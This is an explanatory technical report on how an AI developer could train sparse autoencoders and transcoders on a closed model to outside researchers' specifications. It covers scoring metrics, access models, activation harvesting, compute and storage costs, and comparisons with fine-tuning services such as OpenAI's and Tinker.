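# Sparse dictionary training run by a model's developer to outside researchers' specifications

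## What is a sparse dictionary, and why can an outsider not train one on a closed model?

A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions, learned from data, that helps people read a language model's internal activity. The sum of a few of these directions closely approximates the model's internal state at any one point. People can often tell what a single direction stands for, such as a topic or a turn of phrase, so dictionaries are useful in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how AI models arrive at their outputs.

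Training a large dictionary takes billions of samples of that internal activity. If a model is closed, its developer (the company that holds it) keeps its weights, the learned numbers that define it, private, and only the developer can collect these samples. An outside researcher could instead write a specification of the dictionary for the developer to train on its own machines, and the developer could return the dictionary or its scores.

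### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. For example, "computation" might become "com", "put" and "ation". Each token then becomes a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is several thousand in large models. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately.

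Each sublayer computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one, so the vector that travels up through the model is a running sum. Researchers call it the residual stream. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give the state after layer l as, in slightly simplified notation,

h_l = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_l + m_l)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector, and a_k and m_k are the outputs of the attention sublayer and the MLP in layer k. After the last layer the model compares the final state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities for the next token.

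An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one point inside it. The hook point is the layer and position from which a researcher reads activations, and it affects which features the researcher can find. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) read activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through the network because they expected to find many features there that did not yet serve only to predict the next token.

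A single number in an activation can seldom be interpreted on its own. Interpretability researchers generally think that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, and that it uses many more directions than the space has coordinates. If so, each coordinate helps represent many concepts. A sparse dictionary is an attempt to recover the directions.

### The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

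The most common kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the activation it receives. Written for an activation x with d numbers, the form that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets out is

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a list f of n numbers, one for each feature. The number of features n is at least d and usually far larger. The function σ sets entries of f to zero, and after training nearly all entries are zero on any given token. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value in f, plus a constant vector b_dec.

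Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small. With n at least as large as d, the network could achieve this by copying every activation perfectly, which would explain nothing, so training also requires that few features be active at a time. The older way to impose this requirement is a penalty. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version, in which σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the training loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. Here ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature levels, and the coefficient λ sets how heavily it counts.

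The penalty pushes every active feature's level towards zero, including levels that ought to be high, and the researcher can reach the desired sparsity only by trying different values of λ. Gao and colleagues instead used TopK, a function that keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. Some features still die, meaning that they stop responding to anything partway through training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in some of their runs. With a particular starting point for the encoder and an extra loss term that revives dead features, the figure was 7% in their largest dictionary. A researcher's specification for someone else's training run should include such choices, since leaving them out could ruin the run.

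Once training ends, a researcher looks at the passages on which a feature is active and tries to name what they share. Names are easy to get wrong. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" is too broad for this feature, yet it does well on a common automatic test. Researchers can also use a feature to steer the model. Anthropic trained a dictionary on the residual stream of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, then added a constant amount of one feature's direction to the model's internal state, which changed the text it produced.

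A transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP and learns to predict the vector that comes out. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) distinguishes transcoders, which imitate a step of computation, from sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a state. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder as also learning to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs.

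### Three basic scores

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The developer sets it directly in a TopK dictionary, as the number k, while in a dictionary trained with a sparsity penalty it results from training. OpenAI's dictionary for the base version of GPT-4o, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) documents, has 2.1 million features and a k of 64, so about one feature in 33,000 is active on each token.

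Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over tokens, and x̄ is the mean activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the fraction on the right the "fraction of variance unexplained". A dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would score 1. The score is hard to interpret without L0. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of equal size on the same layer of Meta's open model Llama-3.1 8B. A TopK dictionary with 32 active features scored 0.681. A dictionary with JumpReLU, a design in which features switch on above a learned threshold, scored 0.763 but had about 100 active features, so the higher score could be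 due to the design or to the extra active features.

Loss recovered measures how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when the dictionary's reconstructions take the place of its own activations. It takes three runs of the model over the same text, as *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) lays out: one with the original activations, one with the reconstructions at the hook point and one with zeros there. If CE is the average prediction error (cross-entropy) in each run, then

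loss recovered = (CE_zeros − CE_reconstructed) / (CE_zeros − CE_original)

Anyone with saved activations can compute L0 and explained variance. Measuring loss recovered requires running the model, because its later layers must process the altered vector to produce a prediction to score.

The measure also makes a dictionary look better than it is. Suppose the prediction error is 2.0 in the untouched model, 2.2 with the reconstructions and 12 with zeros. The score is 98%, mostly because the zeros raise the error so much. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary, which had 16 million features, scored 98.2%, yet with its reconstructions in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A researcher who receives scores from a developer would therefore want the three raw errors as well.

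### What an ordinary interface leaves out

Outsiders can readily train dictionaries on models they have access to. Karvonen and colleagues, most of them independent or at small organisations, trained more than 200 on two small open models, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* covers open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The published work on closed models comes from their developers. OpenAI's staff trained the GPT-4 dictionary and released a viewer for browsing its features, but for GPT-2, a small open model, they released the dictionaries themselves.

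Most people reach a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which takes in text and returns text. At best, Chlenski and colleagues report, such interfaces add the log-probabilities of a few likely next tokens, and the Claude and GPT-5 families give users none at all. A little algebra shows how far this falls short. If z is the model's state after the last layer and u_t is the stored vector for token t, then

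log P(t) = z · u_t − C

where C is a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting the values for two tokens removes C and leaves z · (u_t − u_s), which is a single number: the extent of z along one direction, and that direction is itself unpublished. A few log-probabilities thus yield a few numbers about the last layer. To train a dictionary for a middle layer, a researcher needs every coordinate of a different vector, for token after token.

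Outsiders can study an open model instead, but their findings may not carry over to a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues tested how similarly eleven models respond to the same inputs. They asked the models yes-or-no questions, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the answer shifted. Between open and closed models, the typical agreement on answers (a squared correlation, where 1 is perfect) was 0.67, but agreement on which sentences affected the answer most was only 0.40. Models that gave the same answer often relied on different parts of the prompt. This is only indirect evidence about dictionaries, since sentences in a prompt are not features. Comparing features directly would require the closed model's activations, which outsiders can't access.

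*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts ways of working with a model into five categories. The table adds what each would contribute to training a dictionary.

| Category | What the researcher can do | Use for a sparse dictionary | Available from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts, read outputs and token probabilities, adjust how the model picks tokens | Yields no activations | Prompting from all three; token probabilities from OpenAI only |
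| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, on chosen data or with a chosen loss | Changes the model, yields no activations | OpenAI only, for base GPT-3 models |
| Inspecting | Read weights, activations, gradients or the residual stream, or run custom functions on them | Enough for training, L0 and explained variance | None |
| Modifying | Change internal values while the model runs | Necessary for loss recovered | None |
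| Meta-information | Learn about training data, architecture and related models | Helps in choosing text and hook point | Families of related models from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The most important entry is the one for custom functions, where Bucknall and Trager's example is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the text from activations. They point out that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the activations it learns from. The same holds for a sparse dictionary, because training one also means taking in activations, measuring an error and updating the dictionary's own weights. But a trained dictionary reveals more about the model than a probe does, so a developer has more reason to hesitate before releasing one. A simple linear probe for one property has about d weights, while a dictionary has a direction of d numbers for each of perhaps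 millions of features, all expressed in the model's internal coordinates.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed twelve AI researchers, who agreed that interpretability requires more access than other safety research. One said that with present understanding "you'd need everything", including full access to the code. The interviewees disagreed about whether outsiders could experiment without seeing exact values. One thought researchers understood some internal structures well enough to do so. Another objected that any such scheme would reveal a good deal about the architecture, such as the number and sizes of the model's components. This objection applies to dictionaries, because the number of entries in a single decoder direction reveals d.

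Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API without access to model internals because the internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. The concern about sensitivity still applies, but the one about immature methods has weakened. In 2023, one of their interviewees believed that no interpretability technique was computationally practical for the largest models, and the following year OpenAI published its GPT-4 dictionary.

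### The proposal and its alternatives

The idea of sending the analysis to the model is older than these dictionaries. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should let people use AI systems without giving them the information needed to copy them. He compared this to DNA synthesis laboratories that screen each order. For interpretability, he suggested that an outside researcher upload a tool that automates the analysis, and that the developer run it on the model and send back the results. As an alternative, he proposed deeper access for approved researchers who agree to keep sensitive details confidential. He did not settle how deep an analysis could go before it revealed too much.

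To have a sparse dictionary trained under this proposal, a researcher submits a specification that names the model version, the hook point, the text, the type and size of dictionary and the training settings. The developer runs the text through the model, collects the activations, trains the dictionary on them and computes the scores. It then returns either the trained dictionary or the scores alone. The activations and the model's weights never leave the developer's systems. The researcher uploads less than in Shevlane's sketch, since a specification can be a list of settings with no code. But the job takes longer, and its main product, the dictionary, is a large object learned from the model's activations.

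The developer could instead export the activations, and the researcher could then train as many dictionaries as they liked without having to ask again when a setting turned out badly. One problem is size, since Koriagin and colleagues estimate that training at scale can take several terabytes of stored activations. The bigger problem is leakage. Bucknall and Trager warn that anyone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately infer the weights without much trouble, so a developer that exported activations freely would be some way towards publishing the model.

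Handing over the weights would remove every restriction on research, including those on measuring loss recovered and on steering. It would also let the recipient retrain the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take the weights back. Researchers who submit a job instead give up most of that freedom, but the developer can refuse a request, limit its size or stop offering the service.

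As of December 2026, no developer appears to offer to train sparse dictionaries on a closed model to outsiders' specifications. Some existing arrangements are partly similar. In 2024 Anthropic invited people to test an experimental Beta Steering API that let them steer a subset of Claude's features. Those features came from a dictionary Anthropic had already trained, and the testers had no say in its design. In a separate pilot, outside research groups studied how people use Claude while Anthropic kept all raw data and computation on its own servers. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the groups could publish unwelcome findings. The pilot used conversation data, but similar terms could govern dictionary training.

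Specialists from the company Faculty are to observe Anthropic's models during training, with access close to that of Anthropic's own teams, according to a November 2026 article in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, *Firma, która kontroluje Anthopic, jest od niego podwójnie zależna*. Anthropic sets the terms, and a contract with one auditor does not help researchers elsewhere who want a dictionary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is among the continuing calls for wider access. The most similar technical service to developer-run dictionary training is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an academic service in the United States that runs researchers' code on the internals of open models.

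## How would a submitted training job run, step by step?

The developer would have to check the specification, collect the activations (the harvest), train the dictionary, score it, and review the results before they leave its systems. Researchers have carried out most of these steps on models they can access, and their tools and published accounts show how such a job could run.

### The specification

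SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to an open-source library for training dictionaries on open models, lists the settings that a researcher chooses before a run. A specification for a closed model could contain much the same settings:

```
model_version:    example-model-2026-10-01, precision as served to users
hook_point:       residual stream, 50% of the way through the layers
text_source:      FineWeb, stated revision; passages of 1,024 tokens;
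                  leave out start and end markers
token_count:      3,000,000,000
dictionary_type:  sparse autoencoder, BatchTopK, with dead-feature revival
input_scaling:    divide by one constant (mean squared length = 1)
width:            65,536
sparsity:         k = 64
optimiser:        Adam (0.9, 0.999); batches of 4,096;
                  learning rate 0.0003, falling to 0 over the last fifth
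seed:             1 for starting weights, 2 for shuffling
evaluations:      L0; explained variance; three raw prediction errors;
                  share of dead features; sparse probing
```

The model version must specify both the weights and the numerical precision at which they run. For example, Moonshot AI releases its open model Kimi K2 Thinking with most of its weights rounded to 4 bits, and the documentation, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, explains how to convert them to other formats. A developer that serves a model in one format but collects activations in another may train the dictionary on activations that differ slightly from those that occur in use.

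SAELens identifies hook points by names such as "blocks.12.hook_resid_post", which means the residual stream after block 12. Outsiders don't know how many layers a closed model has, and its developer may not want to tell them, so it is more practical for them to specify a layer as a fraction of the model's depth. Google's researchers chose layers this way for the open Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of dictionaries for these models, with the widest choice of sizes at four layers about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

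The dictionary can learn only features that occur in the text it is trained on. FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, would suit a general-purpose dictionary but not a study of how a chatbot behaves in conversation. For the chat versions of Gemma, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from public datasets, had the models answer them and trained on the results. They started from dictionaries they had already trained on ordinary text, which made training faster and more stable. That text came from the same mix Google had used to train the models. A closed model's developer could offer its own training mix too, though the researcher might then be unable to read the passages on which a feature is active.

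The number of tokens needed to train a dictionary depends on the model's size. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its work on Kimi K2 Thinking, puts the number at tens of millions for small models and billions for a model as large as Kimi K2 Thinking.

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of activations instead of the k largest for each token. Each token still has k active features on average, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. SAELens' guide recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU and describes plain TopK as a legacy design. According to the guide, the library saves a finished BatchTopK dictionary in JumpReLU form, with fixed thresholds, so that it can process one token without the rest of a batch. A researcher who specified BatchTopK would therefore receive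 a JumpReLU dictionary, and the developer should make this clear.

McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths of about 16,000 to 1 million features and target L0 values between 10 and 150. They trained most combinations once and repeated only one per group with other seeds.

Input scaling is easy to forget, but without it, settings that work at one layer can fail at another, because the length of raw activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers. McDougall and colleagues divide all activations from a layer by one constant. Koriagin and colleagues scale each activation to length 1, which discards any information in how activation length varies between tokens.

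The optimiser updates the dictionary's weights after each batch, and the learning rate sets how large its steps are. A specification can't simply ask for the standard settings, because published ones differ too much. Koriagin and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0003, while McDougall and colleagues used 0.00007. Adam, a common optimiser, smooths updates by averaging recent ones. Koriagin and colleagues kept this smoothing on, but McDougall and colleagues turned it off.

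The seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices. It affects the dictionary's starting weights and the order in which the dictionary receives activations. One seed doesn't have to control both, and the training library OpenMOSS has a separate setting for shuffling.

The researcher should name individual evaluation tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin checks six tests from the standard suite and advises against two that switch features off and measure the effect on simple classifiers. At some settings, scores on these two tests fell as training went on, as though the dictionary were getting worse. He found one form of sparse probing the most reliable, which measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from a few features.

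### A fixed menu or the researcher's own code

The example specification contains no code. The developer has written the training program, and the researcher chooses options and numbers. These choices cover most of what appears in published dictionary work: the common dictionary types, any width or sparsity, different learning rates, and repeated seeds.

A menu cannot cover a method until the developer adds it. SAELens' *Creating Custom SAE Architectures* gives the example of a Matryoshka dictionary. Its loss includes the usual reconstruction error, plus terms that measure how well the first 1,024 features and the first 4,096 features each reconstruct the input by themselves, so that the early features have to form a usable small dictionary. In SAELens this takes a few dozen lines of code, most of them in the function that computes the loss.

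A researcher who can change the loss can also get at the activations. In SAELens, the function that computes the loss receives every batch of raw activations. Any numbers it reports as metrics go into a log, which users commonly send to an outside website. Another function can rewrite the dictionary's weights just before the program saves them. A dishonest researcher could use either function to copy activations out. A file the size of a 65,536-feature dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking could hold about 131,000 complete activations, and a reviewer who saw only a large array of numbers might not notice them.

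The developer would have to read every submission closely, or run it in an isolated environment with no network access and then inspect all of its output. Isolation blocks the log but not the dictionary file, because the researcher has to receive that file. Custom evaluation code raises the same problem, since it also receives activations. NDIF, which runs researchers' code on open models, faces less risk because anyone can already download those models' weights.

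With a menu, the developer reviews each option once and then only has to check that the numbers in a specification are within limits. But a menu offers little to researchers who want to invent better dictionaries rather than use existing types to study a model.

A compromise is to let researchers propose new dictionary types. SAELens stores each type under a name that a configuration can request. A researcher could develop a new type on an open model, publish the code and submit it to the developer. If it passed review, everyone could request it from then on. The researcher would wait weeks or months for the first run, but later users would not.

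Some methods need the running model as well as new code in the training program. McDougall and colleagues finished training a few of their dictionaries by inserting each dictionary's reconstructions into the running model and adjusting the dictionary so that these changed the model's predictions less. This training sends error signals back through the model, so stored activations are not enough. The developer would have to keep the model loaded and connected to the trainer throughout, which costs more and exposes the model more.

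### Checking the specification

Software can do most of the checking. It would confirm that the model version and hook point exist, that the dictionary fits in the available memory and that the job is within the researcher's allowance. SAELens requires the length of the activations, which the researcher cannot supply, so the developer's software would fill it in.

The software should also write out the value of every setting that the researcher left blank and send the completed file back for approval, because defaults can change a result without anyone noticing. SAELens, for example, sets k to 100 if the user gives no number. Even the dictionary's number format can matter. According to SAELens' guide, dictionaries often train poorly in the 16-bit format bfloat16, for reasons the library's developers have not worked out.

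If researchers can supply their own text, someone has to review it for problems such as personal data. Using a public dataset avoids this review and makes it more likely that the developer has already stored suitable activations.

### Harvesting the activations

On a small model, a researcher can collect activations with a hook, a short function that copies a layer's output each time the model runs. Kimi K2 Thinking is too large for the usual research code. It has a trillion parameters (learned numbers), of which 32 billion are used for each token, and it needs eight GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. Goodfire mentions 100 tokens a second as the speed of a naive approach. At that rate, collecting activations for 3 billion tokens would take 347 days.

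Companies that serve models to the public already solve the problem of speed with inference servers, which keep many GPUs busy with many requests at once. Goodfire therefore added harvesting to SGLang, an open-source inference server. The techniques that make such a server fast also make it hard to tell which activation belongs to which token. The server joins text from unrelated requests into one long row of tokens. It cuts long documents into chunks and processes them at different times. It also splits the work within each layer across the eight GPUs, so partway through a layer no GPU has the complete result. And it often replays pre-recorded sequences of GPU operations, which makes it hard to add a hook that runs only under certain conditions.

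Goodfire avoided the last two complications. It read the residual stream just after the model added the MLP's output, when the GPUs had already combined their partial results. It also did without the pre-recorded sequences, which are mainly useful when a model writes text one token at a time. In harvesting, the text already exists, so the model can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel, which is much faster. If a researcher wants activations from the model's own answers, the developer can generate the answers first and then run the transcripts through the model like any other text.

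The activations then have to get from the GPU to disk without holding up the model. Goodfire does this in stages:

1. The GPU copies the activations to a reserved area of its own memory, which is very quick, and the model carries on. A small record notes where the copy is and which tokens it came from.
2. A separate process on the main processor waits until the copy is complete, then moves it to the computer's main memory.
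3. Another process separates the batch into individual documents, labels each activation with its document and position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

If the server has cut a document into chunks, the last process calculates each token's position in the document by adding its position within the chunk to the chunk's starting position. Mistakes here would be hard to spot because a sparse autoencoder learns only from the vectors, so the dictionary would train normally and its explained variance would look fine. But anyone who looked up the passages where a feature was active would find the wrong ones and misname the feature.

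Goodfire used this system to harvest activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB. Each eight-GPU machine handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines could finish in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware.

Other open-source developers have since made this easier. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* (Schmitt-Ulms) describes a built-in way to save activations in vLLM, another widely used inference server. Servers can already pass a large model's activations to a small helper model that guesses upcoming tokens, so vLLM sets up a dummy helper that only stores the activations it receives. The first version ran on a single machine and made the model wait while it wrote to disk.

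An add-on called *vLLM-Lens* handles models that span several machines. In its developers' test on a model with 30 billion parameters, it was 8 times as fast as hooks in the standard research library and about 20% slower than vLLM without harvesting. They ran the test on the computing cluster they had tuned it for, so the results may overstate its speed. Even so, they suggest that copying the activations adds little to the time it takes to run the model.

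Most of these tools read only the residual stream. A transcoder needs both an MLP's input and output vectors, which doubles the storage for each layer. The monitoring tool DMI can capture MLP outputs while a model is serving users.

A developer with its own private serving software could not simply install any of these. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all trained dictionaries on their own models, so they must already have a way to harvest activations.

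### Training and scoring

Neighbouring tokens in a document produce similar activations, and a dictionary learns poorly from long runs of similar examples, so the trainer has to mix activations from many documents. SAELens fills a pool in memory, shuffles it, trains on half and then refills it. A complete shuffle is better but requires every activation to be on disk first, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, so it is an option for a developer that stores the activations it collects.

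The optimiser adjusts the dictionary after every 4,096 activations, or about 732,000 times for 3 billion tokens. The trainer needs no connection to the model. The SAELens trainer accepts correctly sized batches of activations from any source, so a developer could feed its private activations into public training code that researchers have already tested on open models.

Before the full run, the developer could test the settings on a small sample. At Goodfire's speed, one machine can collect activations for 10 million tokens in about 12 minutes. A sample of that size would be enough to reveal a misspelt dataset name or a learning rate that makes training diverge, but it could miss features that die much later in training.

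The developer computes L0 and explained variance on activations it kept out of training. Koriagin and colleagues set aside a million tokens for this. To compute loss recovered, the developer must run the model again with software that can replace activations as well as read them. McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each. Running the model over that much text three times, as the measure requires, would take a machine about seven and a half minutes at Goodfire's harvesting speed.

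Longer evaluations can take more compute than training. On a model with only about 2 billion parameters, each of several tests took Chanin 20 to 40 minutes of GPU time. He also tested snapshots from throughout training, and these evaluations took 500 to 650 GPU-hours in total, compared with 84 for training the dictionaries. A developer would probably run the scores that need little compute on every job and the longer evaluations only on the finished dictionary.

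### Reviewing and returning the results

If the researcher only chose options from a menu, the review before release is fairly simple. The developer's own program wrote the dictionary file, so software only has to confirm that the file contains the expected arrays and that the log contains the agreed scores. If the researcher supplied code, someone must also consider whether it could have hidden activations in the dictionary's weights. It is harder to decide whether the developer should release a dictionary at all, or only its scores.

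The researcher then receives the approved results, the completed specification and a run record. If the results include the dictionary, the developer should first adjust the dictionary's weights to work on unscaled activations, as McDougall and colleagues do, or supply the scaling constant. The developer also has to decide whether to keep the harvested activations, and the arithmetic strongly favours keeping them.

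### What the job would cost in storage and computing time

Goodfire does not give the width of its dictionary or how long it took to train. The estimates in this table are this report's own, based on Goodfire's token count and harvesting speed, the vector length in Moonshot AI's documentation (7,168 numbers), and an assumed dictionary width of 65,536 features.

| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate |
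|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 3 × 10⁹ tokens × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes | 43 TB |
| Dictionary parameters | 2 matrices × 7,168 × 65,536 | 940 million |
| Dictionary file | 940 million × 2 bytes | 1.9 GB |
| Harvest | 3 × 10⁹ tokens ÷ 14,000 a second × 8 GPUs | 476 GPU-hours |
| Training | 6 × 940 million × 3 × 10⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ a second) | 12 GPU-hours |

The 43 TB is consistent with the 33 TB that Goodfire reports after compression. The dictionary is about 23,000 times smaller than the activations, so it is easy to send to a researcher.

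The training estimate uses a common rule of thumb of 6 operations per parameter per token. For each activation, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the dictionary computes its reconstruction, and in about four more operations when the program works out how to change that parameter. The estimate also assumes that one GPU would achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

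On these figures, the harvest takes 40 times as much computing as the training. If ten researchers each wanted a different dictionary for the same layer, running every job from scratch would take the developer about 4,880 GPU-hours, while sharing one harvest would take about 594. Koriagin and colleagues likewise note, for research on open models, that dictionaries of different sizes, sparsities and types can share one set of activations. They also found that training can reuse a smaller set several times with little loss, which would reduce the computing needed for the harvest.

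Jobs can share a harvest only if they use the same model version, hook point, text and passage length. SAELens' guide likewise includes an instruction to keep these settings identical when training on saved activations. A sensible developer would therefore publish a short list of harvests and encourage researchers to choose from it. New harvests would be the exception because they take a lot of computing. Researchers would lose some choice of text and layer, but they could try many more dictionaries.

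The estimate of 12 GPU-hours is probably too low. Goodfire's harvest implies that each GPU performed only about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, counting two per token for each of the 32 billion active parameters. If training ran at the same rate, it would take 42 GPU-hours. Reading the data could also slow training, because a single GPU would have to read a gigabyte of activations every second to finish in 12 hours.

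Chanin's measurements allow a more pessimistic estimate. He needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train a dictionary of 32,768 features on 1.5 billion tokens from a small Gemma model, although the formula predicts less than one hour. Much of the 12 hours must have been spent running Gemma. Even if all of it had been spent training the dictionary, the same inefficiency would bring the example job to about 149 GPU-hours, less than a third of the GPU time needed for the harvest.

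Training could take longer than the harvest for a wider dictionary, because training time grows in proportion to the number of features while harvest time stays the same. For a dictionary with 2.1 million features, the size of OpenAI's for GPT-4o, training on these activations would take about 376 GPU-hours. Training time would exceed harvest time above about 2.7 million features, or above about 740,000 if training were only as efficient as Goodfire's harvest. Specialised software that skips inactive features can shorten training.

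Covering several layers also makes training a larger share of the computing. One pass through the model produces the activations of every layer, so harvesting all 61 layers of Kimi K2 Thinking would take little more computing than harvesting one. But the raw activations would take up 2.6 petabytes, and training a dictionary for each layer would take about 716 GPU-hours, more than the harvest. Dictionaries that span layers, such as cross-layer transcoders, need even more computing. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

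A large company can store this much data. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes to produce Gemma Scope 2. For a service to outsiders, a developer would more likely collect activations at a few depths in one pass, as Google's researchers did for their widest range of dictionaries, and keep the activations as long as requests for that model version came in.

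## What do fine-tuning services and NDIF already show?

Researchers and companies already run training jobs and experiments on models hosted on other people's machines. OpenAI fine-tunes its closed models for customers by training a finished model further on examples they supply. Thinking Machines, an AI company, fine-tunes open models and lets the customer direct each step. NDIF runs researchers' own code inside open models. None of these services exists to train dictionaries, but together they have most of the parts a dictionary service would need.

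### OpenAI's fine-tuning interface

A customer uploads a file of examples and sends a request that names the file, a model and a training method. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* offers three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it writes its own answers and a grader scores them.

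There are few other settings. The customer can choose 1 to 50 epochs (full passes through the examples), a batch size of 1 to 256 examples and a learning-rate multiplier, or leave any of these on "auto", and can also supply a seed. OpenAI's software queues the job, trains the model, and returns a file of training metrics and the new model's name. The customer can then send prompts to the new model but can't download it, and both models' weights stay on OpenAI's servers.

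A fine-tuning service is very close in form to a submitted dictionary job. The developer of a closed model takes a short list of settings from an outside user, runs the training automatically and returns something useful without revealing any weights.

Dictionary training has different inputs and outputs from fine-tuning, though. OpenAI's customers supply the text they train on, whereas a dictionary is trained on activations, which the developer wants to protect. A fine-tuning customer usually wants to use the resulting model and needs only its name to do so, but someone who has a dictionary trained usually wants to examine it.

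OpenAI's settings would also be too coarse for dictionary research. The learning rate multiplier scales a rate that OpenAI has chosen, so customers can compare their own runs. A researcher repeating published dictionary work has to specify the actual rate, since published rates differ widely.

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning lets customers write the grader as a Python script, which OpenAI runs. Customers can also choose graders that compare strings, measure how similar two texts are or use another model to score the output, and they can combine several graders with a formula. So at least one closed model's developer runs outsiders' code during training. But the risk is small, because the grader receives only text that customers could get by prompting the model. A researcher's own loss function for a dictionary would receive activations, which prompting doesn't provide.

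OpenAI can also send a job's metrics to the customer's account at Weights & Biases, a website for tracking training runs. This reveals little, because OpenAI's own program controls which numbers are logged. A dictionary service with a fixed menu could do the same, so that researchers could see a run going wrong before it finished.

### The closure of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

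OpenAI also plans to shut down its hosted evaluation tools on November 30, 2026, and has advised customers to move to other software. Researchers who rely on a developer for training and scoring could lose both.

The 60-day rule is an example of how a commercial timetable can clash with research. A group that fine-tuned a model in April and spent May and June analysing the saved answers could no longer do another training run if a reviewer asked for one in July.

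OpenAI's notice shows that a service with paying customers can stop taking jobs within eight months of the first notice. It gives no reason for the closure, so it is not evidence that such services fail commercially. A dictionary service would probably have far fewer customers, many of them academics with little money, so the commercial case for keeping it open would be weaker. Researchers planning a project of several years around it would need the developer to commit to a minimum lifetime, a notice period and enough time for them to finish their work.

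A downloaded dictionary would still exist after the service ended, unlike a fine-tuned model on OpenAI's servers. However, nobody outside the company could apply the dictionary to new text without access to the closed model's activations.

### Tinker: the customer writes the training loop

With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer without a GPU. When the program needs the model, it calls one of a few functions, and Thinking Machines' GPUs do the work:

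- `forward_backward` takes a batch of examples and a loss function. It runs the model, measures the loss and computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each trainable weight. If the program calls it several times in a row, the gradients add up.
- `optim_step` updates the weights using the accumulated gradient.
- `sample` generates text from the model in its current state.
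- `save_state` stores the progress so far.

The customer decides the order of these calls, so a program can change the data between steps, stop when the loss rises, or test the model partway through training. Thinking Machines spreads the work over many GPUs and handles hardware failures. The customer can switch to a different model by changing one string in the program.

Tinker doesn't train all of a model's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B:

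y = Wx + BAx

Suppose W has 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, and A reduces x to 32 numbers before B expands it again. A and B together then contain about 459,000 numbers, compared with 51 million in W. Researchers call this pair an adapter, and training changes only the adapter. The customer can download the trained weights and use them elsewhere.

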